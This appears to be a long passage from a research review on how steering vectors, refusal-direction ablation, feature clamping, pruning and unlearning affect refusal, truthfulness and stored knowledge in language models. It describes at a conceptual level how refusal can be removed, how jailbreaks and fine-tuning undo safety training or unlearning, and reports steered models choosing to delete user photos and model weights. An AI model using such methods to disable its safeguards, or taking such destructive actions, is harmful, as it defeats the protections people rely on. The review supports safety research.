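The drop in TruthfulQA scores is also hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of Mahmoud and colleagues' trade-off, that the truthfulness and refusal directions partly oppose each other. For example, if the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and a truthfulness direction is t = (−0.6, 0.8), adding t to an activation reduces its component along r, so steering towards truth weakens refusal, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. An activation of (3, 4) has a component along t of −1.8 + 3.2 = 1.4. Removing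 its refusal component leaves (0, 4), which has a component along t of 3.2. If the two directions were opposed in this way, removing refusal should therefore make a model more truthful.

Arditi and colleagues found the reverse in all 13 models they tested. One of these was Llama 3 8B, which Mahmoud and colleagues also studied, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 51.7 to 48.3 percent. The two experiments scored TruthfulQA differently and intervened in different places, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But a single axis with truth at one end and refusal at the other does not explain both results.

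The small losses on the other tests may understate the side effects of removing refusal, for two reasons. First, Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate direction whose removal changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by more than a set amount. Second, they ran these tests without the chat template, as a public leaderboard did at the time. Models refuse less often without the template, so removing refusal may change their answers more in an ordinary conversation, which uses the template.

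The method of removing the refusal direction also affects how much damage it does to the model. Arditi and colleagues compared ablating the direction with subtracting a fixed multiple of it, which stopped refusals about as well. They measured each model's loss on text the original model had written, where a higher loss means worse predictions. For Llama 3 8B, the loss was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction. Ablation changes the activations for harmless prompts only slightly, because they have only a small component along the refusal direction. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, which pushes those for harmless prompts outside their normal range. The extra damage therefore came from the method, not from what the direction represents.

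### Amplifying refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened refusal instead of removing it. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens of the reply. The researchers clamped these at a high value to see which increased refusals, and chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

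The table compares clamping this feature with two other ways of making the model more cautious. One is a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety, and the other is attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that prompt. The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many jailbreaks.

| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
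|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature at 12 nearly halved the MMLU score. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on any of the three accuracy tests, so refusals don't explain the drop. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics. They initially took this as a sign that refusal might be deeply entangled with the model's general abilities.

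However, the steered model may have lost accuracy on MMLU without losing knowledge. The test offers four options, and the steered model chose C much more often than any other letter. A model that gave its usual answer to a quarter of the questions and chose C for the rest would score about 36 percent (0.25 × 68.8 + 0.75 × 25) without having lost any knowledge. The steered model probably didn't behave exactly this way, but a bias towards one letter could account for much of the drop. Similarly, when a user stated a harmful purpose, Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose the wrong option even though a feature inside the model still distinguished the right one.

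O'Brien and colleagues then ran the control that Mahmoud and colleagues lacked. They took another feature from the same Molotov cocktail reply, one that makes the model discuss Western philosophy, and clamped that instead. The model's scores fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. The model also made factual errors, such as claiming that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

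This control greatly weakens the case for a special link between refusal and factual accuracy. If clamping a philosophy feature does as much damage as clamping a refusal feature, the damage most likely comes from holding a feature at an unusually high value. O'Brien and colleagues similarly attribute the losses to the general limits of feature steering.

The control is only a single feature, though, and it was active during a refusal, so it may be somewhat related to refusal. A stronger test would clamp dozens of random features, each scaled to move the activation by the same distance, and check whether the refusal feature's effect falls outside the range of theirs.

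The system prompt raised refusals of harmful prompts by 11 percentage points and tripled refusals of harmless ones, but MMLU fell by only 0.8 points and the other two scores rose slightly. Refusal can therefore increase moderately without much loss of accuracy. Attention steering reduced accuracy about as much as clamping the feature at 10 did, and the two methods produced similar refusal rates. This could be because frequent refusal interferes with other abilities, but attention steering also draws attention away from the question, which could lower accuracy regardless of refusal.

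O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where amplifying refusal lowered the model's MMLU score from 68 to 59 percent. They did not report a philosophy control for that model.

### Steering vectors for other behaviours

Side effects also occur when researchers steer behaviours with no obvious connection to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested directions for traits such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), openness, hallucination and self-awareness in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They estimated each direction from multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed the trait and the other did not. They took the activation at the letter of the answer that showed the trait and subtracted the activation at the letter of the other answer.

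They then added or subtracted each direction while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, this usually changed the share of harmful replies by less than 15 percentage points, but some changes were much larger. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the share from 4 to 42 percent. With simple jailbreaks, such as instructions never to apologise or decline, some directions raised the share by more than 30 points.

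General damage doesn't easily explain these results, because some steering directions made the models safer. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased harmful replies, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems reduced them. The judge put incomprehensible replies in a separate category, so nonsense didn't count as safe.

The cosine between a steering direction and the refusal direction predicted much of the difference. Steering tended to increase harmful replies when its direction pointed against refusal and to reduce them when it pointed along refusal. For one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between the cosine and the change in harmful replies was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but 0.15 in the smallest, which has 3 billion parameters. Each correlation appears, from the reported p-values, to be based on only about nine directions.

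To test whether the overlap with refusal caused the effect, Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal component from each steering direction before adding it. This shrank the average change in the share of harmful replies by 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model, so the overlap appears to explain only a small part of the effect.

The cosine can therefore correlate strongly with the effect even when the component it measures contributes little to causing it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that the cosine may also reflect a wider overlap with other directions that control refusal, and that later layers may recreate the component they removed. In either case, making a steering direction perpendicular to the best-known refusal direction is not enough to make it harmless.

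### Side effects across many tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly, with five steering methods and 17 sets of questions. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they steered towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination or away from social bias, and tested every other behaviour as well. They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

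entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − original score)²)

If three scores changed by +3, 0 and −4 points, the formula would give √(25/3), or about 2.9. Because it squares each change, an improvement counts as much as a loss, and random variation between runs adds to the total. The formula also doesn't compare the changes with those from steering along an arbitrary direction. A high value therefore shows that steering had side effects, but not that the model represents the behaviours together.

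Steering had the largest side effects on social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgements. It barely changed reasoning, where average entanglement was below 2 percent whichever behaviour was steered. The reasoning tests include school science and expert-level questions that require factual knowledge, so this result agrees with Arditi and colleagues' finding that performance on ordinary knowledge tests barely changes when a model is made to stop refusing.

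Siu and colleagues also report a result similar to Mahmoud and colleagues' trade-off. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B away from what they call intrinsic hallucination, it answered more harmful requests, showed more open bias and got worse at moral judgement, even though they steered only on prompts that seemed to need it. They do not report this combination of effects in the other two models, and successful reductions in hallucination generally had few side effects.

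However, intrinsic hallucination means contradicting a text that the user supplies, not getting a stored fact wrong. Some test questions come with passages that contradict real-world facts, and the model has to answer according to the passage. Steering could improve this score by making the model defer more to the prompt. That would plausibly make it comply with more harmful requests too, and neither change would involve its stored facts.

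Like Arditi and colleagues, Siu and colleagues by default discarded directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. When they left out this check, the side effects increased, often more than doubling. The size of a side effect therefore depends on both the model and how researchers choose the direction, so it is hard to compare studies that chose their directions differently.

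### Agreement with true statements

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) gives an example of steering that seems to make a model deny facts. In each test, a user states an opinion and asks Llama 3 8B whether it agrees, and the model has to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". Buchan tested both sides of 25 topics. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just agreeing with whatever the user says.

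To reduce sycophancy, Buchan subtracted the model's average activation before it agreed from its average activation before it disagreed, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement started at 93 percent and fell by 89 percent. But agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 20 percent.

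A test that used only false or subjective statements would not have shown this. The model already rejected false claims such as "the Earth is flat", so steering could not reduce its agreement with them further, and the direction would have seemed to reduce only sycophancy.

Buchan's measurements suggest that the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. Activations before each kind of agreement varied along mostly different directions. The similarity between the two subspaces was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.32 when Buchan divided the same activations at random. But the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both subspaces. If an estimated steering direction includes parts of both, steering can affect both kinds of agreement even if the model represents them separately.

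A model that denies the Earth is round may still know that it is. The steering direction comes from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing, so adding it should make "no" more likely whatever the statement. Adding the refusal direction had a similar effect in the reply-inversion test. Buchan suggests that the anti-sycophancy direction may overlap with refusal but did not test this. Asking the model to complete "The shape of the Earth is" would show whether it can still recall the fact.

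The loss also depended on the wording of the prompt. The main experiment used a prompt telling the model to reply as a friend in a casual conversation. At half the original steering strength, agreement with correct statements fell by only 3 percent with this prompt, but from 100 to 70 percent with a neutral prompt. A steering method that seems safe in one kind of conversation may therefore cause many more errors in another.

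Buchan also steered along a random direction on a subset of the statements. The falls in sycophantic and factual agreement differed by 7 percentage points, compared with 75 for the real direction. This shows that general disruption to the model did not cause the strong effect on sycophancy. It does not show whether the real direction reduced factual agreement more than a random one would, because the comparison covers only the difference between the two falls.

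### Harmful choices with unchanged accuracy

An experiment on pain, a very different concept, shows that steering can greatly change a model's harmful behaviour without making it less accurate. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models. They used 100 sentences about physical, emotional and other kinds of pain, and 100 control sentences about subjects such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They subtracted the control average from the pain average, then removed the main directions along which the control sentences varied.

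The researchers added this direction to Qwen2.5 models and gave them a choice of buttons. Some buttons did nothing, while others deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Unsteered models chose harmful buttons in 0 to 5 percent of trials. Steered or fine-tuned models chose them in 51 to 94 percent, even when pressing the button brought nothing in return.

The 32-billion-parameter model also answered factual questions, getting 69 percent right with steering and 68.5 percent without. If the steering had disrupted the model's activity in general, its factual accuracy should have fallen too.

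Tagliabue and colleagues ran two more tests to rule out general damage. Steering with random directions and a fear direction of the same length led to far fewer harmful choices. They also had the steered 32-billion-parameter model choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, and it picked the harmful one 94 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if steering had only made its choices random.

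This suggests that, at least in one model and for one direction, the model's tendency to avoid harm can change without affecting its recall of facts. However, choosing a destructive button is different from complying with a harmful request, and Tagliabue and colleagues did not estimate a refusal direction, so the steering might leave the model's ordinary refusals intact.

The way they estimated the direction may also have helped preserve accuracy. They removed the main directions of variation among the control sentences, which probably took out from it much of what the model uses for ordinary text. García-Ferrero and colleagues corrected their political refusal direction in a similar way.

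### Effects beyond general damage

The evidence that side effects go beyond general damage to the model is strongest for harmful behaviour. In the pain experiment, random directions of the same length did not reproduce the harmful choices. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that directions for unrelated traits could raise or lower the rate of harmful replies depending on their alignment with refusal, which general damage would not explain. General damage probably does not fully explain the trade-off Mahmoud and colleagues found either, because truthfulness improved while refusals fell, but their experiment had no random control to show how much it contributed.

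The evidence that changing refusal damages stored facts is much weaker. Among the refusal interventions, steering O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature caused the largest drop in accuracy, but steering their philosophy feature did at least as much harm. Removing the refusal direction had a more specific effect, lowering TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models while barely changing other scores. But this drop seems to reflect how the models respond to misleading questions, not which facts they can recall. Frank's Qwen3-8B experiment is the clearest case of a safety-related intervention disrupting recall, though it did not test how random directions affect accuracy.

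A single experiment on Llama 3 8B could test whether steering truthfulness affects refusal and whether steering refusal affects factual accuracy. Researchers could steer along the hallucination direction and the refusal direction, with both signs and several strengths, and compare the results with those from many random directions that move the activations equally far. At each setting, they would measure refusals of harmful requests, answers to misleading questions, and recall of ordinary facts in plain sentence completions. If truthfulness and refusal share a representation, steering along either direction should change the other behaviour more than the random directions do. If refusal also shares a representation with stored facts, steering along the refusal direction should make the completions less accurate.

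## Whether changes to the weights can separate harmful from harmless knowledge

Most of the interventions described so far change a model's activations while it runs. A developer can also change the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the activations. Two concepts with perpendicular directions can still depend on the same weights, so concepts that look separable in the activations may not be separable in the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can skip a steering step, but has to retrain the model to undo a change to its weights.

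### Looking for a safety subspace

If safety training stored its effects in a separate part of the weights, a developer could protect that part while fine-tuning the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's values from those of the aligned model, the version that had been through safety training. A singular value decomposition then broke the difference into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The top k directions, written as the columns of a matrix U, form the candidate safety subspace. Any later fine-tuning update D splits into two parts:

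inside the subspace: UUᵀD

outside the subspace: D − UUᵀD

Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they built a second version of the subspace from base models they had fine-tuned only on safe replies.

They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, on harmful replies, or on a mixture with 20 percent harmful data, and kept only the part of the update inside the subspace. If the subspace is specific to safety, this part should preserve the rise in harmfulness but not the gain in mathematics. The table shows the results for the mixture when they kept half of the directions, with harm scored from 1 to 5.

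| Part of the update kept | Qwen2.5 1.5B: maths, harm | Qwen2.5 3B: maths, harm | Qwen2.5 7B: maths, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47%, 1.55 | 61%, 1.47 | 74%, 1.30 |
| Random half | 52%, 1.68 | 64%, 1.57 | 75%, 1.48 |
| Top half of the safety directions | 55%, 1.80 | 65%, 1.69 | 75%, 1.60 |
| All | 60%, 2.16 | 73%, 1.99 | 81%, 1.96 |

In the two smaller models, keeping the safety directions preserved more of the harm than keeping random directions did, but also more of the gain in mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, useful or harmful. The 7-billion-parameter model fits this conclusion less well, because keeping its safety directions preserved more of the harm but no more of the mathematics gain. The paper's text presents these figures as a test of removing the directions, but the scores approach those of full fine-tuning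 as the fraction grows, so the figures must come from keeping the directions. When the researchers did remove the safety directions from the mixed update, mathematics scores fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

These tests do not rule out some other subspace that is specific to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the updates themselves. Alignment training makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so both updates should change any weights specific to safety. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. This may be partly because both came from short fine-tuning runs on the same finished model. That explanation is less convincing for the models tuned only on safe replies, where the safety update overlapped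 most with the mathematics update.

They found similar overlap in activations, where two collections of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with mathematics prompts. This is compatible with the evidence for refusal and harmfulness directions, because the measure compares only the directions along which activations are largest. Suppose activations for harmful prompts lie at (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and those for harmless prompts at (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Activations in both sets are largest along the first axis, so their main directions coincide, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly. A concept can therefore have a usable direction even when the overlap is almost complete.

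### A small set of weights for harmful replies

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights instead of subspaces. They first disabled refusal in each model and collected its replies to 412 harmful requests. For each weight W, they calculated

importance = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-probability of the harmful reply. Setting the weight to zero changes L by approximately minus this amount. For a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.5, the importance is −0.1, so removing the weight raises L by about 0.1 and makes the harmful reply less likely. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores, spared any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

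This removed only 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the effects on two models. To measure harmful replies, detection and explanation, the researchers mostly supplied the opening words of an answer because the models might otherwise refuse.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: before, after | Qwen2.5 14B: before, after |
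|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.00 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99%, 100% | 99%, 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmful | 2%, 32% | 0%, 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6, 4.2 | 5.0, 3.9 |
| Requests for an explanation refused | 50%, 100% | 1%, 99% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68%, 64% | 69%, 65% |

The models nearly stopped producing harmful replies but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Orgad and colleagues describe this as a dissociation between generating harm and understanding it. The dissociation is only partial. Llama flagged about a third of harmless requests as harmful, Qwen's explanations scored more than a point lower, and both models refused nearly every request for an explanation unless the researchers started the answer for them.

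Zeroing random weights of similar size in the same matrices changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, so the effect depends on which weights the researchers removed. Removing weights selected for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, removing those selected from replies about malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets for different harms shared many weights with each other and almost none with the set for trivia questions.

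Pruning made the models worse at answering harmless questions about personal finance, a side effect that benchmarks of general ability did not detect. Llama's refusals rose from 2 to 70 percent. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of the questions, but apologised first in 73 percent of cases. Pruning also failed against some attacks. When a prompt contained 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, Llama's harmfulness score was 0.43 before pruning and still 0.24 afterwards.

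Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the ability the pruned models had lost. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model the content of its replies across five categories of harm, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived pruning. But the recovery was partial. A second model rated how useful each reply would be to a malicious user, and its median rating for the unpruned models after the same fine-tuning was 9 out of 10. The pruned models received low ratings more often because some of their replies had the form of a harmful answer but no usable detail. When asked for a tool to write fake reviews, the unpruned Llama produced a full specification, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description.

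### How both results can hold

Ponkshe and colleagues kept or removed large subspaces, which contain much of what a model learns from any training. Orgad and colleagues instead zeroed about one weight in 100,000, after excluding weights needed for ordinary tasks. Zeroing so few weights hardly affects the dominant directions of a matrix, so comparing those directions would not detect these weights.

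The studies also measured different things. The subspace tests show where new learning occurs in a model, whereas pruning shows which weights its existing replies depend on. A model could use a few specialised weights for harmful replies now and still be able to learn harmful behaviour through its general machinery. If so, we would expect the recovery seen after 30 examples.

The two studies also tested models of different sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful replies from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but with a considerable loss of general ability, and they got their best results at 14 and 32 billion. The largest models in the subspace study had 7 billion parameters.

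Training seems to matter as well as size. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of OLMo 3 7B with refusal already disabled, allowing trivia accuracy to fall by at most 10 points. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5 percent in the version fine-tuned on example conversations, and by 94.1 percent after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer good replies to bad ones. They conclude that alignment training concentrates the weights that harmful replies depend on. The later version had also had more training overall, so confirming this would require a controlled comparison.

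By contrast, when the researchers removed weights selected from answers to trivia questions, harmful replies declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. This is partly expected, because a harmful reply needs facts and fluent language. These results mean that a model can lose much of its capacity for harmful replies while keeping its general knowledge, but this method cannot remove general knowledge without damaging the rest of the model.

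### Unlearning dangerous facts

Some knowledge is dangerous in itself, such as methods for making a virus more transmissible. A model that refuses to share this knowledge may still reveal it if someone gets around the refusal, so researchers have tried to remove it from the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information or leads up to it, to avoid spreading the dangerous information itself. A model that guessed would get about 25 percent of the questions right.

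They also introduced an unlearning method that fine-tunes a model on two sets of text. One contains biology papers or computer security material, and the other contains Wikipedia articles. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = ‖h′(x) − t‖² + α‖h′(y) − h(y)‖²

where x is hazardous text, y is ordinary text, h and h′ are the activations of the original and retrained models at a chosen layer, and α sets the balance. The first term pushes activations for hazardous text towards a target t. The second keeps activations for ordinary text where they were.

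Li, Pan and colleagues chose a target meant to make the model resemble a novice. They subtracted the activation for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from the one for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and added a multiple of the difference to the original activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the better-known form of the method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which uses a fixed random vector multiplied by a constant as the target. With this target, later layers receive something close to noise whenever the text is about the hazardous subject.

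With the novice target, the open chat model Zephyr 7B's score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent in computer security, but only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent on MMLU. Yi 34B's score fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent in biology and from 72.9 to 69.0 percent on MMLU.

The small change in the overall MMLU score hides larger losses in subjects close to the knowledge being removed. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. One reason is that the retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, which protect general knowledge but include little that would protect harmless virology. Li, Pan and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computer security, but found that unlearning worked better without them, because these texts could teach the model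 what it was supposed to forget.

The benchmark mixes harmful and harmless knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people judged that 20 of 128 sampled computer security questions did not test dangerous knowledge. If Zephyr had kept its original accuracy on that share of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored about 28 percent. Its score of 24.9 percent suggests that it lost some harmless knowledge too, though a sample of 128 questions gives only a rough estimate.

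Newer methods try to change the weights more selectively. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses null-space projection, which confines a change to directions that the retained knowledge does not use. On Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B, the method lowered scores on hazardous knowledge further than RMU did and kept slightly higher MMLU scores, although these stayed below the original models'. But *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such projections protect general abilities but not the harmless topics closest to the hazardous ones. Instructions for repairing a security flaw and for exploiting it use much the same vocabulary, and, according to the paper, a model processes them similarly until its deeper layers.

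### What unlearning does to refusal and truthfulness

Researchers can also use misdirection to test whether removing hazardous facts disturbs refusal. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the target with directions for particular concepts. They trained models either to add a direction to their activations on hazardous text or to ablate it. Their refusal direction came from a probe that separates harmful from harmless instructions, so it may partly represent harmfulness. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

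| Training on hazardous text | Hazardous-knowledge score | MMLU | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 98.1% |
| Add a random direction | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% | not given |
| Add the refusal direction | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100% | not given |
| Ablate a random direction | 57.5% | 63.4% | not given | 98.1% |
| Ablate the refusal direction | 38.4% | 55.1% | not given | 1.9% |

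Adding a random direction lowered the hazardous-knowledge score about as much as adding the refusal direction did, but barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Suppressing hazardous knowledge therefore does not by itself make the model refuse more. Similarly, adding a random direction in Zephyr left accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA almost unchanged (38.4 percent, compared with 39.0 percent originally), while adding a truth direction raised it to 44.9 percent.

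The last row is weak evidence of a shared representation. Ablating the refusal direction removed both refusals and much of the hazardous knowledge, but the random ablation is a poor control because removing a random direction barely changes an activation. MMLU also fell by nearly 9 points when the model learned to ablate the refusal direction, which suggests that the damage extended well beyond hazardous biology.

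Refusal also changed on text unrelated to biology or computer security. The researchers changed activations only on hazardous text and kept them fixed on Wikipedia articles, yet Llama then refused every harmless instruction in the test. Wikipedia articles contain no requests, so using them as the retain set may have done little to preserve how the model responds to instructions.

### Editing a single fact

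Unlearning targets a whole subject, but researchers can also change one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues, who proposed that MLPs store facts, treated an MLP's output matrix W as a map from a key k for the subject to a value v for its properties. Their method, ROME, inserts a new value v* for the key k*. Its formula is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The new matrix gives exactly v* for k*. For any other key k, the output changes by a fraction of the same correction:

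fraction = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

If C is the identity matrix, k* = (1, 0) and another subject has the key (0.3, 0.95), the fraction is 0.3, so the second subject receives 30 percent of a correction meant for the first. MEMIT, a later method from the same research group, spreads the changes over several layers so that it can edit thousands of facts at once.

An edit can also change too little. Suppose it changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the model. A prompt about the tower uses the edited key, but a prompt asking for landmarks in Paris starts from a different key and may still produce the tower, so the model's answers can contradict each other.

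Judging from the formula, an edit could affect refusal if harmful requests produce keys similar to k*, or if the new value itself contains something that promotes refusal. The second is plausible because the direction that Dang and colleagues trained into the model determined whether it refused. Researchers could test how much either matters by measuring refusals after many edits to unrelated facts, with random values of the same size as a control.

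### Suppressed or erased

A model may still hold hazardous knowledge even if it scores low on questions about it. Li, Pan and colleagues argued that their unlearning method did more than hide the knowledge. Linear probes on the unlearned models' activations scored only slightly above chance, and an automated search for a jailbreak failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original models in fewer than 50. But both tests examine activations or outputs, which the method could scramble while leaving the facts in the weights.

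*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows that a model's score can fall without any knowledge being erased from its weights. The method redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It lowered Zephyr's computer security score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, close to the result of retraining, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.9 to 58.1.

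Relearning is a better test. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used a copy of Zephyr that had been unlearned with negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to give hazardous text a lower probability. This copy scored 26 percent on the biology questions. After three passes through a small set of biology texts, it scored 51 percent, and with 60 texts it scored 63 percent. A version designed to resist relearning rose only to 36 percent with 60 texts. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates.

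Fast relearning suggests that the knowledge survived, but the new texts might also have taught some of it. Researchers can tell the difference by comparing the model with one that never learned the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dangerous biology. They listed key terms from some 24,000 biology papers and looked for documents containing at least two of those terms. Their strict filter removed all such documents, which made up 8.4 percent of the main training set and 9.4 percent of a smaller set used at the end. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the smaller set and restored many of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

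The filtered models stayed close to chance on questions they had to answer without seeing the options, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the biology papers. For comparison, the researchers used circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that trains a model to make its activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly reversed its effect. That text was unlikely to have taught the model the hazardous facts, so the model must have kept them through circuit breaking. The filtered models did not improve with the same fine-tuning.

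Multiple-choice scores can be a misleading measure of unlearning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent on the biology questions. An unlearned model that scores 29 percent therefore does worse than a strategy that requires no knowledge of biology. One would expect this if unlearning disrupts how the model reads such questions, whether or not it also removes particular facts.

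Filtering did not measurably harm abilities outside biology. Its effect on harmless knowledge close to the target is less clear. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately, but left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of general ability because these subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Li, Pan and colleagues found that unlearning caused the greatest loss in virology, so the comparison between filtering and unlearning is missing for the subject where it matters most.

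The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt, and did well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with each question. Models with circuit breaking did not. Filtering evidently removed the facts but not the ability to reason about the subject, and circuit breaking disrupted that reasoning without removing the facts. Combining the two gave better protection against most attacks, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

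### Keeping chosen knowledge in chosen weights

Filtering virology out of the training data produces a model that no one can use for virology, including vaccine developers. A developer can instead train on all the data but store knowledge of a chosen subject in weights that can be removed later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking the gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training. When a training text is about the chosen subject, the mask restricts its updates to certain weights. Setting those weights to zero after training should then remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

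*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) improved the technique and used it to confine biology knowledge to certain weights in a model trained on Wikipedia. It compared this with two data filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Confining biology gave a better balance between losing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than either filter, and mislabelled articles affected it less. This may be because, once certain weights specialise in biology, the model also uses them to process unlabelled biology articles, so training on those articles mostly changes those weights. An article that a filter misses can change weights throughout the model.

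In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module to the network for each restricted subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Switching a module off gave nearly the same results as training on data with that subject filtered out, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else. A developer could therefore offer a version with the virology module to approved laboratories and one without it to the public.

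These results show that training can place a subject in its own weights, so the overlap found in ordinary models is not inevitable. But the labels on the training data determine what those weights learn, and they mark a text as virology, not as harmful. Switching off the module therefore removes the knowledge needed to design a vaccine along with the knowledge needed to alter a virus. Separating the two would require labels that distinguish them, but many of the underlying facts are needed for both.

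## Interventions and monitors meant to keep the two apart

Most developers can't train a new model with a separate module for each subject, so they have to work with the overlap their model already has. They can correct an intervention so that it avoids the concepts they want to protect, restrict it to certain prompts, or first retrain the model to make the concepts easier to change. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on safety, and few of the tests show whether the model can still recall facts.

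### Projecting out a protected concept

The simplest correction takes a steering vector s and removes its component along a protected direction p of length 1:

s′ = s − (s·p)p

Subtracting from a steering vector s its component along a protected direction p gives a corrected vector s′. Adding s′ leaves the activation's component along p unchanged at the layer where it is added, but the correction also removes part of the intended effect. For example, if p = (1, 0) and s = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6 and s′ is (0, 0.8), which has a component of only 0.64 along s. In general, if s has length 1 and its cosine with p is c, s′ keeps 1 − c² of the original effect along s.

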